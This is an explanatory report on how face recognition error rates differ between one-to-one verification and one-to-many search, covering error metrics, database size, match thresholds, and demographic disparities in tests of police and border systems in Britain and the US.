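# Why the Same Face Recognition Model Causes Different Harms in Verification and in Search, and What This Means for Evaluating AI

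## What a face recognition model computes and how it is used

Face recognition software estimates how alike two faces are, so that a machine or a person can decide whether two images show the same individual. Britain's automatic passport gates, known as eGates, use it. A traveller looks into a camera and, according to the government's guidance *At border control*, the gate checks the face against the photo in the passport. Police film people walking down a street and use the same kind of software to compare every face with a list of people they want to find.

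The same system can do both verification and search. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) runs a matching service called the Traveler Verification Service. According to GAO's *Facial Recognition Technology*, a 2020 report from the audit office of the US Congress, the service can compare a traveller with a single passport photo or search for the traveller among many photos. Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC*, a January 2026 article on an official inventory of government AI, reported that the phone app Mobile Fortify sends photos taken by immigration agents on the street to CBP systems for matching, and that the Japanese company NEC supplies the technology. The House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Mobile Fortify Fact Sheet* names the Traveler Verification Service as one of those systems. The inventory does not describe every connection between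 the systems, so it does not show whether the airport gate and the app run exactly the same version of the algorithm.

A photograph supplied for a passport can also later become one of millions in a search. Guidance from the Home Office (2026), Britain's interior ministry, covers searches of the passport and immigration face databases. POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, reported in 2026 that police forces had searched the passport database too, and that it holds images of more than 45 million people.

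When a model moves between verification and search, its error rates may change even if its code stays the same, and so may the groups with the most errors and the people who suffer from them. If so, a good result in a laboratory test of one job may be a poor guide to the other. In *Demographic Fairness in Face Identification*, Drozdowski, Rathgeb and Busch (2021) ran the same unaltered open-source model, ArcFace, on both jobs. The gap between women's and men's false matches widened, closed or reversed depending on whose faces were in the database.

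Much of the evidence on these questions comes from two public laboratories. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested face recognition since 2000, using algorithms that developers submit rather than the finished products built on them. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's national measurement institute, tests the algorithms that British police use.

### From image to decision

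*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), NIST's large study of differences between demographic groups, describes how a face recognition model works. A detector finds the face in an image, and a feature extractor, typically a neural network, converts the face into a feature vector, a list of numbers that relate to the person's identity. The model contains no record of any particular person. Developers train the network on photographs labeled with who is in them, but in use it mostly processes people who were never in the training data. The software stores each vector in a file called a template, and from then on it no longer needs the photograph.

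Next, a comparator takes two vectors and computes a similarity score, a number for how alike the two faces are. The operator of the system has chosen a match threshold, and the score becomes a decision by a simple rule. For images A and B, with score s and threshold T:

declare a match if s(A, B) ≥ T; otherwise declare no match.

The score has no unit, and each vendor sets its own scale. POST gives 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1, as the threshold in some live police systems. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025) reports much larger scores for software from the French company Idemia, tested for use in police searches. Two images of one person scored between 3,981 and 18,922, while the closest wrong face in a search scored between 1,077 and 3,051. A threshold of 0.6 therefore does not mean a 60% chance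 that two faces belong to one person, and an operator who changes vendor has to choose a new threshold.

A high score does not prove identity either. The volunteers in the Idemia test included a pair of identical twins. The algorithm never mistook one twin for the other, but comparisons between them produced scores in the range typical of two pictures of the same person. The laboratory excluded these comparisons from its count of false positives.

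People often confuse face recognition with face classification. A classifier takes one image and guesses which of a set of categories chosen by its developers, such as sexes or emotions, the face belongs to. Estimation software is similar but outputs a quantity such as age. Recognition always needs two images, and its output concerns the relation between them. In a NIST study, Grother and colleagues complain that much of the debate on bias in face recognition cites two studies that did not test face recognition. Those studies found that software for guessing sex from a face performed poorly on Black women. This is a real defect, but a classifier's error rate is the share of faces it labels wrongly, which cannot show how often a recognition model will mistake one woman for another. When Grother and colleagues tested recognition models directly, they also found large differences between groups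 in most of them.

### How the tests count errors

Verification, or one-to-one comparison, can go wrong in two ways. A false match occurs when images of two different people score at or above the threshold. A false non-match occurs when two images of the same person score below it. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of different-person comparisons that produce a false match, and the false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of same-person comparisons that produce a false non-match.

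An identification search, or one-to-many search, takes one image, the probe image, and looks for the same person in a reference database of stored images. Many papers call the database a gallery. If it lists people whom somebody is looking for, it is a watchlist. Measuring accuracy requires knowing whether the person is in the database, which is information the system does not have. If the person is in the database, the search is mated and the right result is that person. Otherwise, it is non-mated and the right result is nobody. The true positive identification rate (TPIR) is the share of mated searches that return the right person. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of non-mated searches that return at least one person above the threshold.

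| | Verification (one-to-one) | Identification search (one-to-many) |
|---|---|---|
| Unit that the test counts | Comparisons | Searches |
| Wrong person matched | FMR = different-person comparisons scoring T or higher ÷ all different-person comparisons | FPIR = non-mated searches returning anyone above T ÷ all non-mated searches |
| Right person missed | FNMR = same-person comparisons scoring below T ÷ all same-person comparisons | 1 − TPIR, where TPIR = mated searches returning the right person ÷ all mated searches |
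| Settings that move the rates | T | T and the database size N; for TPIR also R, the number of candidates returned |

The two columns look like twins, but their units differ. One search of a database of 180,000 images can involve 180,000 comparisons, and a single false match among them makes the whole search a false positive, which is why FPIR tends to grow with the database while FMR does not. (Some algorithms use shortcuts that skip many of the comparisons.)

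The National Physical Laboratory reports each search rate with the settings used to measure it, because the percentage means little without them. Its Idemia test used 3,513 mated and 3,914 non-mated searches against about 180,000 images. At a threshold of 2,010, the result was FPIR(180000, 2010) = 5%, meaning that one in twenty non-mated searches returned at least one candidate. At the much stricter threshold of 7,727, the result was TPIR(180000, 1, 7727) = 95%, where the 1 means that only the top-ranked candidate counted.

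Neither rate reflects how many strangers a search returns. A mated search counts as a success under TPIR if the right person is anywhere among the candidates returned, even if the list also includes strangers. A non-mated search that returns six strangers raises FPIR no more than one that returns a single stranger. The laboratory therefore defines a further measure, selectivity, which is the average number of candidates above the threshold in a non-mated search. When the algorithm could not extract a face from a picture, the laboratory counted the search as returning nobody, which lowers TPIR if the person was in the database and counts as a correct result if not.

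### Five deployment modes

A deployment mode is the task a model is used for. The international standard that Drozdowski and colleagues quote defines two basic tasks. Verification is "the process of confirming a biometric claim through biometric comparison", and identification is a search of a database for a person's record. In practice, identification covers several quite different jobs, so it helps to separate five modes in all.

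The simplest use is verifying a claimed identity. A traveller who presents a passport at an eGate claims to be the person in its photograph, and the system tests this claim with one comparison. Face unlock on a phone works the same way. Grother and colleagues note that a second attempt usually corrects a false non-match. Travellers who cannot get through a British gate go to an officer, but a referral is weak evidence of a face recognition error, since the government's page *Problems with ePassport gates (eGates)* lists other causes, such as a missing digital permission to travel.

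A system can also admit anyone it finds in a database, without the person first claiming an identity. CBP uses such a system at US airports, under a rule it published in the Federal Register (2025). Before a flight, the agency gathers photographs of everyone on the passenger list from the passport, visa and border crossing photographs it already holds, and converts them into templates. A camera photographs each traveller, and the matching service searches that small database. If it finds a match, a departing traveller may board and an arriving one goes on to an officer's inspection. If it finds none, staff check the travel document by hand or take fingerprints. There is no passenger list for people who cross the land border on foot, so the service makes a one-to-one comparison between the live photograph and the travel document. The rule describes both procedures as verifying identity. By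 the definitions above, the airport procedure is an identification search, and an FMR alone does not describe its errors.

Britain may eventually do the same. The government announcement *8 and 9 year olds now eligible to use eGates* (2026) mentions work on a contactless border that would confirm travellers' identities without requiring them to show a passport.

In live watchlist use, a match singles a person out instead of letting them through. Grother and colleagues call this negative identification, because the operator presumes that the people in front of the camera are not in the database. Their example is a casino that checks for gamblers it has banned. British police call their version live facial recognition, and by March 2026, according to POST, 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales used it. According to the Home Office factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), the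 system compares each passer-by with the watchlist and deletes the data at once if nothing matches. If it raises an alert, an officer nearby decides whether to act. The factsheet puts the chance of identifying someone on the watchlist at 89%, and the chance of a false alert at 1 in 6,000 at worst with a watchlist of 10,000 images. In this report's terms, the first figure is a TPIR, whose denominator is people on the watchlist, and the second is an FPIR, whose denominator is everyone else.

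In the fourth mode, an officer who has stopped somebody photographs them with a phone and immediately searches a database. POST explains that police do this mainly to identify a person who cannot or will not give a name. South Wales and Gwent police use such an app, and London's Metropolitan Police is trying one. For its Idemia test, the National Physical Laboratory assumed that the phone would show up to six candidates and that the officer would judge whether any was correct. Image quality is usually good because the officer can take another picture. The American app Mobile Fortify is also used this way, but on a far larger scale. It draws on government databases with more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026).

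In an investigative search, which British police call retrospective facial recognition, the person in the picture is absent and usually unknown. The image may come from a security camera, a video doorbell or social media, so its quality varies widely. *Police use of facial recognition* reports that police in Britain run more than 25,000 such searches a month on the Police National Database, which holds over 16.5 million facial records according to POST. The search returns a candidate list, which ranks the most similar faces. The National Physical Laboratory assumed lists of up to 200 faces, though real ones may be shorter. A trained operator reviews the list and passes any match to an investigator.

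Some investigative searches use no threshold at all. In NIST's (2021) shorthand, T = 0 means investigation and T > 0 means identification. With the threshold at zero, a system set to return 50 candidates returns 50 for everyone, including people who are not in the database, so FPIR is always 100% and can't be used to evaluate the model. Grother and colleagues conclude that group differences in false positives are "immaterial" in such a search, and that what matters is how well people judge the candidates. The distinction is less sharp in British practice, where a search can both limit the number of candidates and require each one to meet a threshold.

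### One threshold for everybody

A system that has a threshold usually has only one. Grother and colleagues report that the vast majority of biometric systems compare every score with the same fixed threshold, whatever the camera, the lighting or the person's age, sex or race. Operators may need to choose a different threshold for a different use, because image quality shifts the scores, but the same threshold applies to everyone within that use.

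Applying a separate threshold to each group is difficult because the system would have to know which group a stranger belongs to. A photograph from a street camera doesn't show this reliably, so a second algorithm would have to guess, and it could also be less accurate for some groups than for others. Separate thresholds are more feasible at a passport gate, because a passport states its holder's sex and age. Even so, Grother and colleagues considered thresholds tailored to individual users and rejected them. Drozdowski and colleagues are more open to thresholds that vary by demographic group, but they propose them only as a subject for future research.

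Many academic papers evaluate models as if each group had its own threshold. Suppose a gate uses one threshold for everyone, and at that threshold the FMR is 1 in 10,000 for one group and 1 in 1,000 for another. A researcher who raises the threshold for the second group until its FMR is also 1 in 10,000 will report only that this group has more false non-matches. At the gate, however, the second group would have ten times the first group's FMR, and fewer false non-matches than the paper reported. Grother and colleagues therefore ask for both error rates for every group at the same threshold.

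With a fixed threshold, a difference in scores between groups affects people only if it moves some scores across the threshold. In the Idemia test, mated searches at a threshold of 7,727 found 97.4% of Asian subjects and 92.5% of Black subjects, which shows that the two groups' scores differed. At 3,500 the searches found everyone in both groups, so the difference had no effect. That result comes from 401 volunteers and mostly good photographs, however, and the National Physical Laboratory warns that scores can shift with image quality, so a threshold that is harmless for clear portraits may cause harm with blurred security footage. In a search with no threshold, scores set the order of the candidate list, so even a small difference can determine whose face an investigator sees.

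## How database size and the share of absent people change what a match means

Working out the error rate of a search from the error rate per comparison takes a further calculation, because a single false match makes the whole search a false positive. This calculation does not work for some algorithms.

### From one comparison to a whole search

Suppose that a person who is not in the database walks past a camera, and that the model has a known FMR at the chosen threshold. The chance that a single comparison stays below the threshold is 1 − FMR. If the search makes N comparisons, and the result of one has no bearing on the result of another, the chance that all of them stay below it is (1 − FMR)^N. In every other case the search returns at least one stranger, which is what FPIR counts:

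FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*, a technical note from 2022, gives this as the binomial model of a search. It also gives an approximation for cases where FMR is much smaller than 1/N:

FPIR ≈ N × FMR

According to Grother and colleagues, systems that control access by verification typically aim for an FMR between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. At the strict end of that range, 1 in 100,000, the two formulas give:

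| Images in the database (N) | N × FMR | FPIR from the full formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 1.0% |
| 18,000 | 18% | 16.5% |
| 180,000 | 180% | 83.5% |

A threshold that lets only one stranger in 100,000 through a gate would produce a false alert for one in six unlisted people who pass a camera with an 18,000-image watchlist. With 180,000 images, the same threshold would produce one for five in six.

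The approximation N × FMR becomes too high as N grows. With 180,000 images it gives 180%, which is impossible for a probability. The product is still useful as the selectivity, the average number of strangers that a non-mated search returns. With 180,000 images, that average is 1.8, but some searches return several strangers and about one in six returns none.

CBP's pre-flight searches are far smaller. With one photograph for each of 300 passengers, the same FMR gives an FPIR of only 0.3%. An airline gate can therefore search at a threshold suitable for verification, while a street camera with a long watchlist cannot.

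### What the formula takes for granted

The formula holds only if the algorithm carries out a search as N separate comparisons, which NIST reports most do. The comparisons must also be independent and have the same chance of a false match. Neither condition holds for real faces, although NIST extends the formula to groups with different false match rates.

Some people resemble many others. Imagine that one person in 100 has an FMR of 1 in 1,000, and that the other 99 never produce a false match. The average FMR is again 1 in 100,000, and for 180,000 images the formula again gives an FPIR of 83%. The true figure would be 1%, because only that one person in 100 would trigger false positives, in almost every search for them.

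Databases also hold several pictures of the same person. The National Physical Laboratory runs its tests with a set of police custody photographs that has about 180,000 images of about 116,000 people. A stranger who resembles one picture of somebody will probably resemble the others. Clustering of either kind puts several false matches into the same search, and FPIR counts them as one. FPIR is therefore lower than the formula gives, and N × FMR is an upper limit.

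That limit is reliable only if somebody measured the FMR on images like those in the search. King (2023), in *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification*, reports that blur or low resolution in the probe image can significantly increase FPIR. Poor images can also make a system miss people who are in the database. Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, set a threshold using clear police photographs and then applied it to degraded ones. The system still rejected nearly everyone who was absent from the database, but at the worst quality it accepted fewer than 2% of those who were present. An FMR measured on passport-style portraits is therefore a weak basis for calculating error rates on security footage.

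### The price of a stricter threshold

An operator who wants few false alerts from a long list has to work backwards from FPIR to FMR. Solving the formula for FMR gives

FMR = 1 − (1 − FPIR)^(1/N) ≈ FPIR ÷ N

The College of Policing, which sets standards for police in England and Wales, suggests that a live system's FPIR should be below 1 in 1,000 in most situations. This guidance appears in the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026). With 18,000 images in the database, an FPIR of 1 in 1,000 requires an FMR of about 1 in 18 million, which is 180 to 18,000 times stricter than the usual verification targets.

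The operator can lower FMR only by raising the threshold, which also rejects more genuine matches. Two pictures of one person may score low because the person has aged, turned away or stepped into shadow. In the Corsight test, with a watchlist of about 180,000 images, raising the threshold from 45 to 60 cut FPIR from 1.20% to 0.05%. It also cut TPIR from 93.8% to 86.7%, so the system missed about seven more of every hundred listed people.

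The increase in misses can be much larger. Grother and colleagues report that when one algorithm searched US police photographs, lowering FPIR to 1 in 10,000 made it miss half of the people who were in the database. They attribute this to very high scores between different people, and they expected their data to include identical twins, fraternal twins and other siblings. A threshold high enough to exclude a person's twin will also exclude many pictures of that person.

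### How the best wrong score rises

The formula describes how often at least one stranger scores above a fixed threshold. A larger database also tends to raise the top-ranked stranger's score, because it is the highest of N wrong comparisons. This matters for investigative searches, which use no threshold. In a database of 1,000, the top stranger's score will be roughly one that only 1 in 1,000 wrong comparisons reach, and in a database of a million, one that only 1 in a million reach. The right person's score depends on two photographs of that person, so adding strangers to the database does not change it.

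*What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) reports how the best match's score rises with database size when the person searched for is absent. The researchers used the ArcFace model to search police photographs of Black men for a small set of people who were not in the database. On a scale where 1 means identical vectors, the best match scored 0.181 on average with 500 images, 0.249 with 5,000 and 0.406 with 24,000. They searched for no more than eight people per database, and only the difference between the smallest and largest databases was statistically significant. The largest database also came from a later release of the photograph collection, so size may not explain the whole increase. However, a larger 2024 study by Pangelinan and others, which the paper cites, also found that scores for wrong matches rose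 as more people were added to the database, while scores for correct matches barely changed.

Accuracy depends on the gap between the right person's score and the best wrong score, and a weak system starts with a small gap. Friedman, Stern and colleagues (2019), in *Biometric Performance as a Function of Gallery Size*, simulated a biometric with artificial features in place of real faces. The right person ranked first in about 58% of searches with 1,000 people in the database and in fewer than 15% with 64,000. The decline followed the logarithm of the database size, so each doubling lowered the rate by about the same number of percentage points. Adding features could keep accuracy steady, and the number of features needed also grew with the logarithm of the database size. A model that extracts more information from a face can therefore stay accurate with a much larger database, which is why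 accuracy in modern systems does not fall as sharply as it did in this simulation.

Poor images shrink the gap again. Pangelinan and colleagues ran ten separately trained versions of one modern model and accepted a result only if all ten ranked the same person first. With clear photographs, the ten agreed for almost everyone who was in the database, whether it held 2,500 people or 12,500. The researchers then reduced the probe images to 14 by 14 pixels, which left about five pixels between the eyes. Agreement for people in the database fell to 46% with the smaller database and 33% with the larger. Across all tests, image quality had far more effect than the size or make-up of the database, although 12,500 people is very few compared with the millions in a national police database.

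### Algorithms with a flat false positive rate

The binomial formula is wrong for a significant minority of algorithms. In their 2019 tests, Grother and colleagues found that the FPIR of search algorithms from Idemia, NEC, Aware, Toshiba, Tevian and Real Networks hardly depended on database size. They point to the scores that strangers received in databases of 1.6 million and 12 million people. Under the formula, a small FPIR should be about 7.5 times higher in the larger database. On many measures, one of the NEC algorithms was also the most accurate that NIST had tested.

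Shortcuts that skip comparisons do not explain this. The software still looks for the most similar faces, so Grother and colleagues do not expect these shortcuts to reduce false positives.

A better explanation starts with information that a search has and a one-to-one comparison lacks, which is how the probe scores against everybody else. NIST writes that these algorithms "stabilize the right tail of the impostor distribution", meaning that they keep the highest scores of strangers at about the same level whatever the database size. NIST does not describe the steps. Pangelinan and colleagues review one possible method, based on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. The software takes the probe's top scores, fits a curve to their decline, and estimates how likely it is that the best one belongs to the right person. A face that resembles many people produces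 many high scores, so the best one no longer stands out. A larger database also raises the top scores together, so a stranger's adjusted score can stay about the same.

It is unclear whether Idemia or NEC does this. Grother and colleagues write that Idemia publicly described how it made differences between groups undetectable. They cite the same source when they mention a developer's proposal to change the cost function, the measure of error that a network learns to reduce during training. Better training could even out the scores of different groups, but false matches would still add up over a longer list. Keeping FPIR flat therefore probably also requires some adjustment during the search.

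Such an adjustment makes the score for a pair of images depend on who else is in the database, so the formula no longer has the fixed FMR it needs. If FPIR stays at 1% while the database grows from 1.6 million to 12 million people, the chance of a false match per comparison has to fall from 1 in 160 million to 1 in 1.2 billion. No one-to-one test could produce both numbers. NIST concludes that the error rate of these algorithms can be measured only by running actual searches. Keeping FPIR flat may also lead to more missed matches, because the software in effect requires a stronger match as the database grows.

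Assumptions about how FPIR changes with database size matter a great deal when the database is large. The National Physical Laboratory's Idemia test measured an FPIR of 5% with a database of 180,000 images. The Police National Database has 16.5 million records. With a database that large and the same threshold, 99% of non-mated searches would return a stranger if the binomial formula applied, compared with about 5% if FPIR stayed flat. NIST's finding concerns Idemia algorithms from 2019 or earlier, so a buyer of a newer version would have to test it at more than one database size to know which estimate is closer.

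### From a test list to a street list

The laboratory faced this problem of scale when it tested Corsight Apollo 4. It used video from five days of live police operations in London and Cardiff in 2022, during which 401 actors, extras and police cadets had walked through the crowds about ten times each. To measure FPIR, the laboratory ran the video against a watchlist of about 180,000 custody photographs that included none of these volunteers. To measure TPIR, it added their pictures to the list.

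A list of 180,000 is much longer than police have used on the street, so the laboratory converted the results with a rule for a list c times as long:

FPIR(c × N, T) ≈ c × FPIR(N, T)

TPIR(c × N, 1, T) ≈ TPIR(N, 1, T)

The rule for FPIR restates the approximation N × FMR, which holds only when FPIR is small. TPIR hardly changes as the list grows because a listed person's own score does not depend on the rest of the list. A longer list makes the system miss that person only if a stranger's picture scores higher, which is rare when false positives are rare.

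At a threshold of 55, which some police deployments have used, the observed FPIR was 0.17%, or about 1 in 570. Dividing that rate by ten gives 1 in 5,700 for a watchlist of 18,000, and dividing it by 100 gives 1 in 57,000 for a watchlist of 1,800. TPIR is 89% at all three watchlist sizes. The laboratory tested only the longest list, but the official summary, Science and Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm*, mentions both shorter ones among the settings considered, so a reader could easily assume that they were tested too.

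Keeping the false alert rate steady as a watchlist grows means missing more of the people on it. Under the rule, a watchlist of 18,000 at threshold 50 and one of 180,000 at threshold 60 should both have an FPIR of about 1 in 2,000. But TPIR falls from 91.7% at the lower threshold to 86.7% at the higher, so the tenfold longer list comes with five more misses for every hundred people who are on it.

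The figure of 1 in 5,700 is uncertain for two reasons. First, if the FPIR of Corsight's algorithm does not change with list size, dividing by ten is a mistake, and the rate with 18,000 images is still close to 1 in 570. The laboratory's report gives no measurement at a second list size that would settle this. Second, the observed rate comes from only seven false alerts, which three volunteers caused. That was too few for the laboratory to find differences between groups at this threshold. The observed rate is 0.17%, with a standard error of 0.13 percentage points, so after scaling, the data are compatible with any rate from practically zero to about 1 in 2,300.

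### Why the share of absent people matters

An officer looking at an alert needs to know how likely it is to be right. That depends on the base rate, which is the share of searches in which the person is in the database, so FPIR and TPIR alone are not enough to calculate it.

At a passport gate almost every traveller is the rightful holder of the passport. Suppose a million travellers, 100 of them impostors, use a gate with an FMR of 1 in 1,000 and an FNMR of 1% (all invented figures). The gate accepts about 990,000 rightful holders and, on average, 0.1 impostors, so an acceptance is almost certainly right. Real impostors would do better, since they can choose a passport whose photograph resembles them, but even if ten of the 100 got through, only about 1 acceptance in 100,000 would be wrong. The gate also rejects about 10,000 rightful holders and at most 100 impostors, so about 99% of rejections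 are mistakes. Grother and colleagues remark that where impostors almost never try, the false negative rate is the only error rate that matters.

Some searches resemble the gate. Grother and colleagues give the example of a cruise ship, where almost everyone boarding is on the passenger list. With a watchlist camera, nearly everyone who passes is absent from the list. Grother and colleagues mention a football ground where cameras compared about 21,000 spectators with a list of about 50 people. Even with so short a list, an FMR of 1 in 100,000 would produce about ten false alerts per game, which could easily exceed the number of banned supporters who turn up.

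Research on face recognition was slow to reflect this. Günther and colleagues (2017), in *Toward Open-Set Face Recognition*, pointed out that in many uses most of the people searched for are not in the database. They turned a standard set of photographs, which researchers by then considered easy for verification, into a search test that included absent people, and this made the same photographs "quite challenging".

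For a live camera, the share of alerts that are right is

(listed people passing × TPIR) ÷ (listed people passing × TPIR + unlisted people passing × FPIR)

One of the London recordings in the Corsight test covers seven hours on Oxford Street and an estimated crowd of 24,000. With a watchlist of 18,000 and an FPIR of 1 in 5,700, a crowd of that size produces about four false alerts. The number of correct alerts depends on how many listed people walk by. The table also shows the results for a system that only just meets the College of Policing's guideline.

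| Listed people in a crowd of 24,000 | Alerts that are right, FPIR 1 in 5,700 | Alerts that are right, FPIR 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 68% | 27% |
| 1 | 17% | 4% |

A system can therefore find 89% of the people it is searching for, give a false alert for only 1 in 5,700 other people, and still be wrong in five out of six alerts on a quiet day. At an FPIR of 1 in 1,000, it could meet the guideline and still be wrong in most of its alerts, even on a busy day.

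Shortening the watchlist raises the share of right alerts only if police keep the people who are most likely to pass that camera. Under the scaling rule, a watchlist of 1,800 cuts false alerts in this crowd from about four to 0.4. But if police shorten the list at random, the number of listed people who pass also falls, from ten to one, so the share of right alerts stays at 68%.

### What police have counted on the street

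Police records show far fewer false alerts from live deployments than these calculations imply. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) logs every use of live facial recognition by the force. From 6 January to 16 October it lists 295 deployments, mostly with watchlists of 17,000 to 18,700 images. Its rows add up to an estimated 4.65 million faces and 2,878 alerts. Police logged 17 of the alerts as false, which is fewer than 1% of them and about 1 per 270,000 faces. An FPIR of 1 in 5,700 would have produced more than 800 false alerts.

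The log does not include the software's name, and its threshold of 0.64 is on a different scale from Corsight's 55, so this is not a second test of the same system. A stricter setting or a better algorithm could explain much of the difference, as could the three volunteers behind the Corsight estimate, if they were unusually easy to confuse with other people. The number of faces is also an estimate, and if some passers-by were counted more than once, the rate per person is higher than the rate calculated from the log.

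Other official figures are similar. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that the Metropolitan Police's previous annual report recorded ten false alerts among more than three million faces, a rate of 0.0003%. The force's announcement, *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), counts 962 arrests in the same period, September 2024 to September 2025. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) shows 55 alerts among about 116,000 faces in six deployments between 12 December 2025 and 9 January 2026. Police logged none of the alerts as false. The watchlists had between about 2,700 and 9,400 images.

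Even with such a low false alert rate, the share of alerts that are right depends on how many of the people scanned are on the watchlist. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), a campaign group's page about a newspaper report, describes a British Transport Police trial at busy railway stations. The cameras scanned over 330,000 faces and produced one alert, which was false. One event is too few to establish a rate, but 1 in 330,000 is close to the Metropolitan Police's figure. Nearly every alert in the Metropolitan Police's street deployments was right, however. The force sends its cameras mostly to places it classes as crime hotspots, and they raised about 15 correct alerts for every 24,000 faces. At the stations, either hardly anyone on the watchlist came past or the system missed them.

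The London log has weaknesses as a measure of accuracy. Its "true" column includes all of the roughly 50 alerts that the log lists as unconfirmed. A few rows also do not add up. In Bromley on 29 September, for instance, the system raised seven alerts that the log lists as neither true nor false. Even if every unconfirmed or unclassified alert was wrong, about 97% of alerts would still be right, so these gaps do not overturn the result.

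A "true" alert means only that the person was the one on the list, and police take no action on many such alerts. Of the 23 alerts in Croydon on 28 February, seven led to arrests, four had other outcomes, and 12 led to no action.

The largest gap in the log is the listed people who walked past without an alert. The log could not include them because nobody knows who they were. If the cameras detected 89% of listed people, as in the Corsight test, they would have missed listed people about 350 times between January and October. But that rate varies. In the National Physical Laboratory's recordings, it ranged from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% at Piccadilly Circus three weeks later, with the same software and threshold. The laboratory could measure it only because volunteers with numbered badges had walked through the crowd and staff had logged every pass.

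## How the match threshold decides which errors occur

Raising the match threshold reduces false positives but increases misses, and the group with the most false positives may not be the group with the most misses. Moving the threshold can therefore change which group has the most errors, as well as the total number of errors. This happened in a test of the software that British police use to search the Police National Database.

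### Testing the police database software

The software is version 5.5 of FaceVACS-DBScan ID, from the German company Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports how it performed on the same faces the laboratory used to test Idemia's algorithm. The 401 volunteers were aged 12 to 76, and 168 were white, 111 Black, 98 Asian and 24 of mixed or other ethnicity.

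The Metropolitan Police had collected 3,914 photographs of the volunteers in 2022: custody-style portraits, phone pictures like those an officer takes on the street, ordinary camera shots and selfies. The laboratory added one portrait of each volunteer to its set of about 180,000 custody photographs. For the mated searches, it searched this database with the other 3,513 photographs. For the non-mated searches, it used all 3,914 photographs and left the volunteer's own portrait out of the database each time.

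These conditions differ from police work. The custody photographs included about 30,000 from each of six groups (Asian, Black and white women and men), a balance that no real police database is likely to have. The volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, whereas an investigator may have only a blurred still from a security camera. Twenty-eight photographs gave odd results, such as a failure to find the eyes, and staff could mark the eyes by hand and search again. Police operators can do this too, if they notice the problem.

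With no threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 of the 3,513 mated searches (99.91%). The right person came second in two of the other searches, and the software could not process the photograph in the third. These three photographs were of a white woman, a Black woman and a Black man, so this measure shows practically no difference between groups. But it covers only people in the database. To count false positives as well, the laboratory repeated the analysis at five thresholds.

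| Threshold | Right person returned (TPIR) | Non-mated searches that returned a stranger (FPIR) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 finds seven more of every hundred people who are in the database and adds a few false positives. Lowering it again to 0.7 finds less than one more per hundred, and nearly a third of the searches for people who aren't in the database then return a stranger.

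### Who is missed and who is mistaken for someone else

At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) was 0.04% for white volunteers, 4.0% for Asian volunteers and 5.5% for Black volunteers. It was 3.8% for women and 1.5% for men, and it was far lower for people over 41 than for younger people. The differences were larger when volunteers were grouped by both ethnicity and sex.

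| Group | Missed at 0.9 | FPIR at 0.8 | FPIR at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 3.1% | 3.0% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 1.0% | 5.3% | 38.6% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 9.9% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 17.0% | 0.4% | 26.8% |
| White women | 7.9% | 0.1% | 14.9% |
| White men | 9.5% | 0.0% | 8.4% |

At a threshold of 0.9, the software missed Black men most often, in 17% of searches. At 0.8, it returned strangers most often for Black women, in 9.9% of searches, compared with 0.4% for Black men. Both patterns also appear at a single threshold, 0.85. There the software missed 4.7% of Black men, more than any other group, and returned no strangers for them. For Black women, it missed 2.0% and returned strangers in 1.2% of non-mated searches, the highest rate of any group.

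This is possible because misses depend on the scores between pictures of the same person, and false positives on the scores between pictures of different people. Both kinds of score seem to have been high for Asian men, which would explain why they had the fewest misses but many false positives. For Black men, both seem to have been low. A single accuracy figure for each group would hide this, and so would saying that the software is "worse for Black people", because how it is worse depends on the threshold.

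The laboratory called a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. The differences in false positives between white volunteers and the Asian and Black volunteers, and between Black women and Black men, were clearly significant (p < 0.001 for both). The difference in misses between Black men and Black women was narrowly not significant (p = 0.051). The evidence that Black men in general have more misses than Black women is therefore weaker than the evidence that Black women have more false positives.

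The size of the largest gap is also uncertain. Newspapers reported that the software produced false positives almost 100 times as often for Black women as for white women, which is the ratio of 9.9% to 0.1%. But the rate for white women equals its standard error, as happens when one volunteer accounts for all of a group's false positives. One more or one fewer such volunteer would change the ratio greatly, but the gap would still be large.

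### A stricter threshold, reversed

Police chiefs knew about these differences more than a year before the public did. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation by Wilding and Boffey for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, describes internal documents of the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates British police forces. In September 2024 the council learned of a National Physical Laboratory review that had found searches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under were more likely to return wrong candidates. The council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The next month it reversed the order because forces complained that they were getting fewer investigative leads.

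According to the documents, the higher threshold cut the share of searches that returned a potential match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit".

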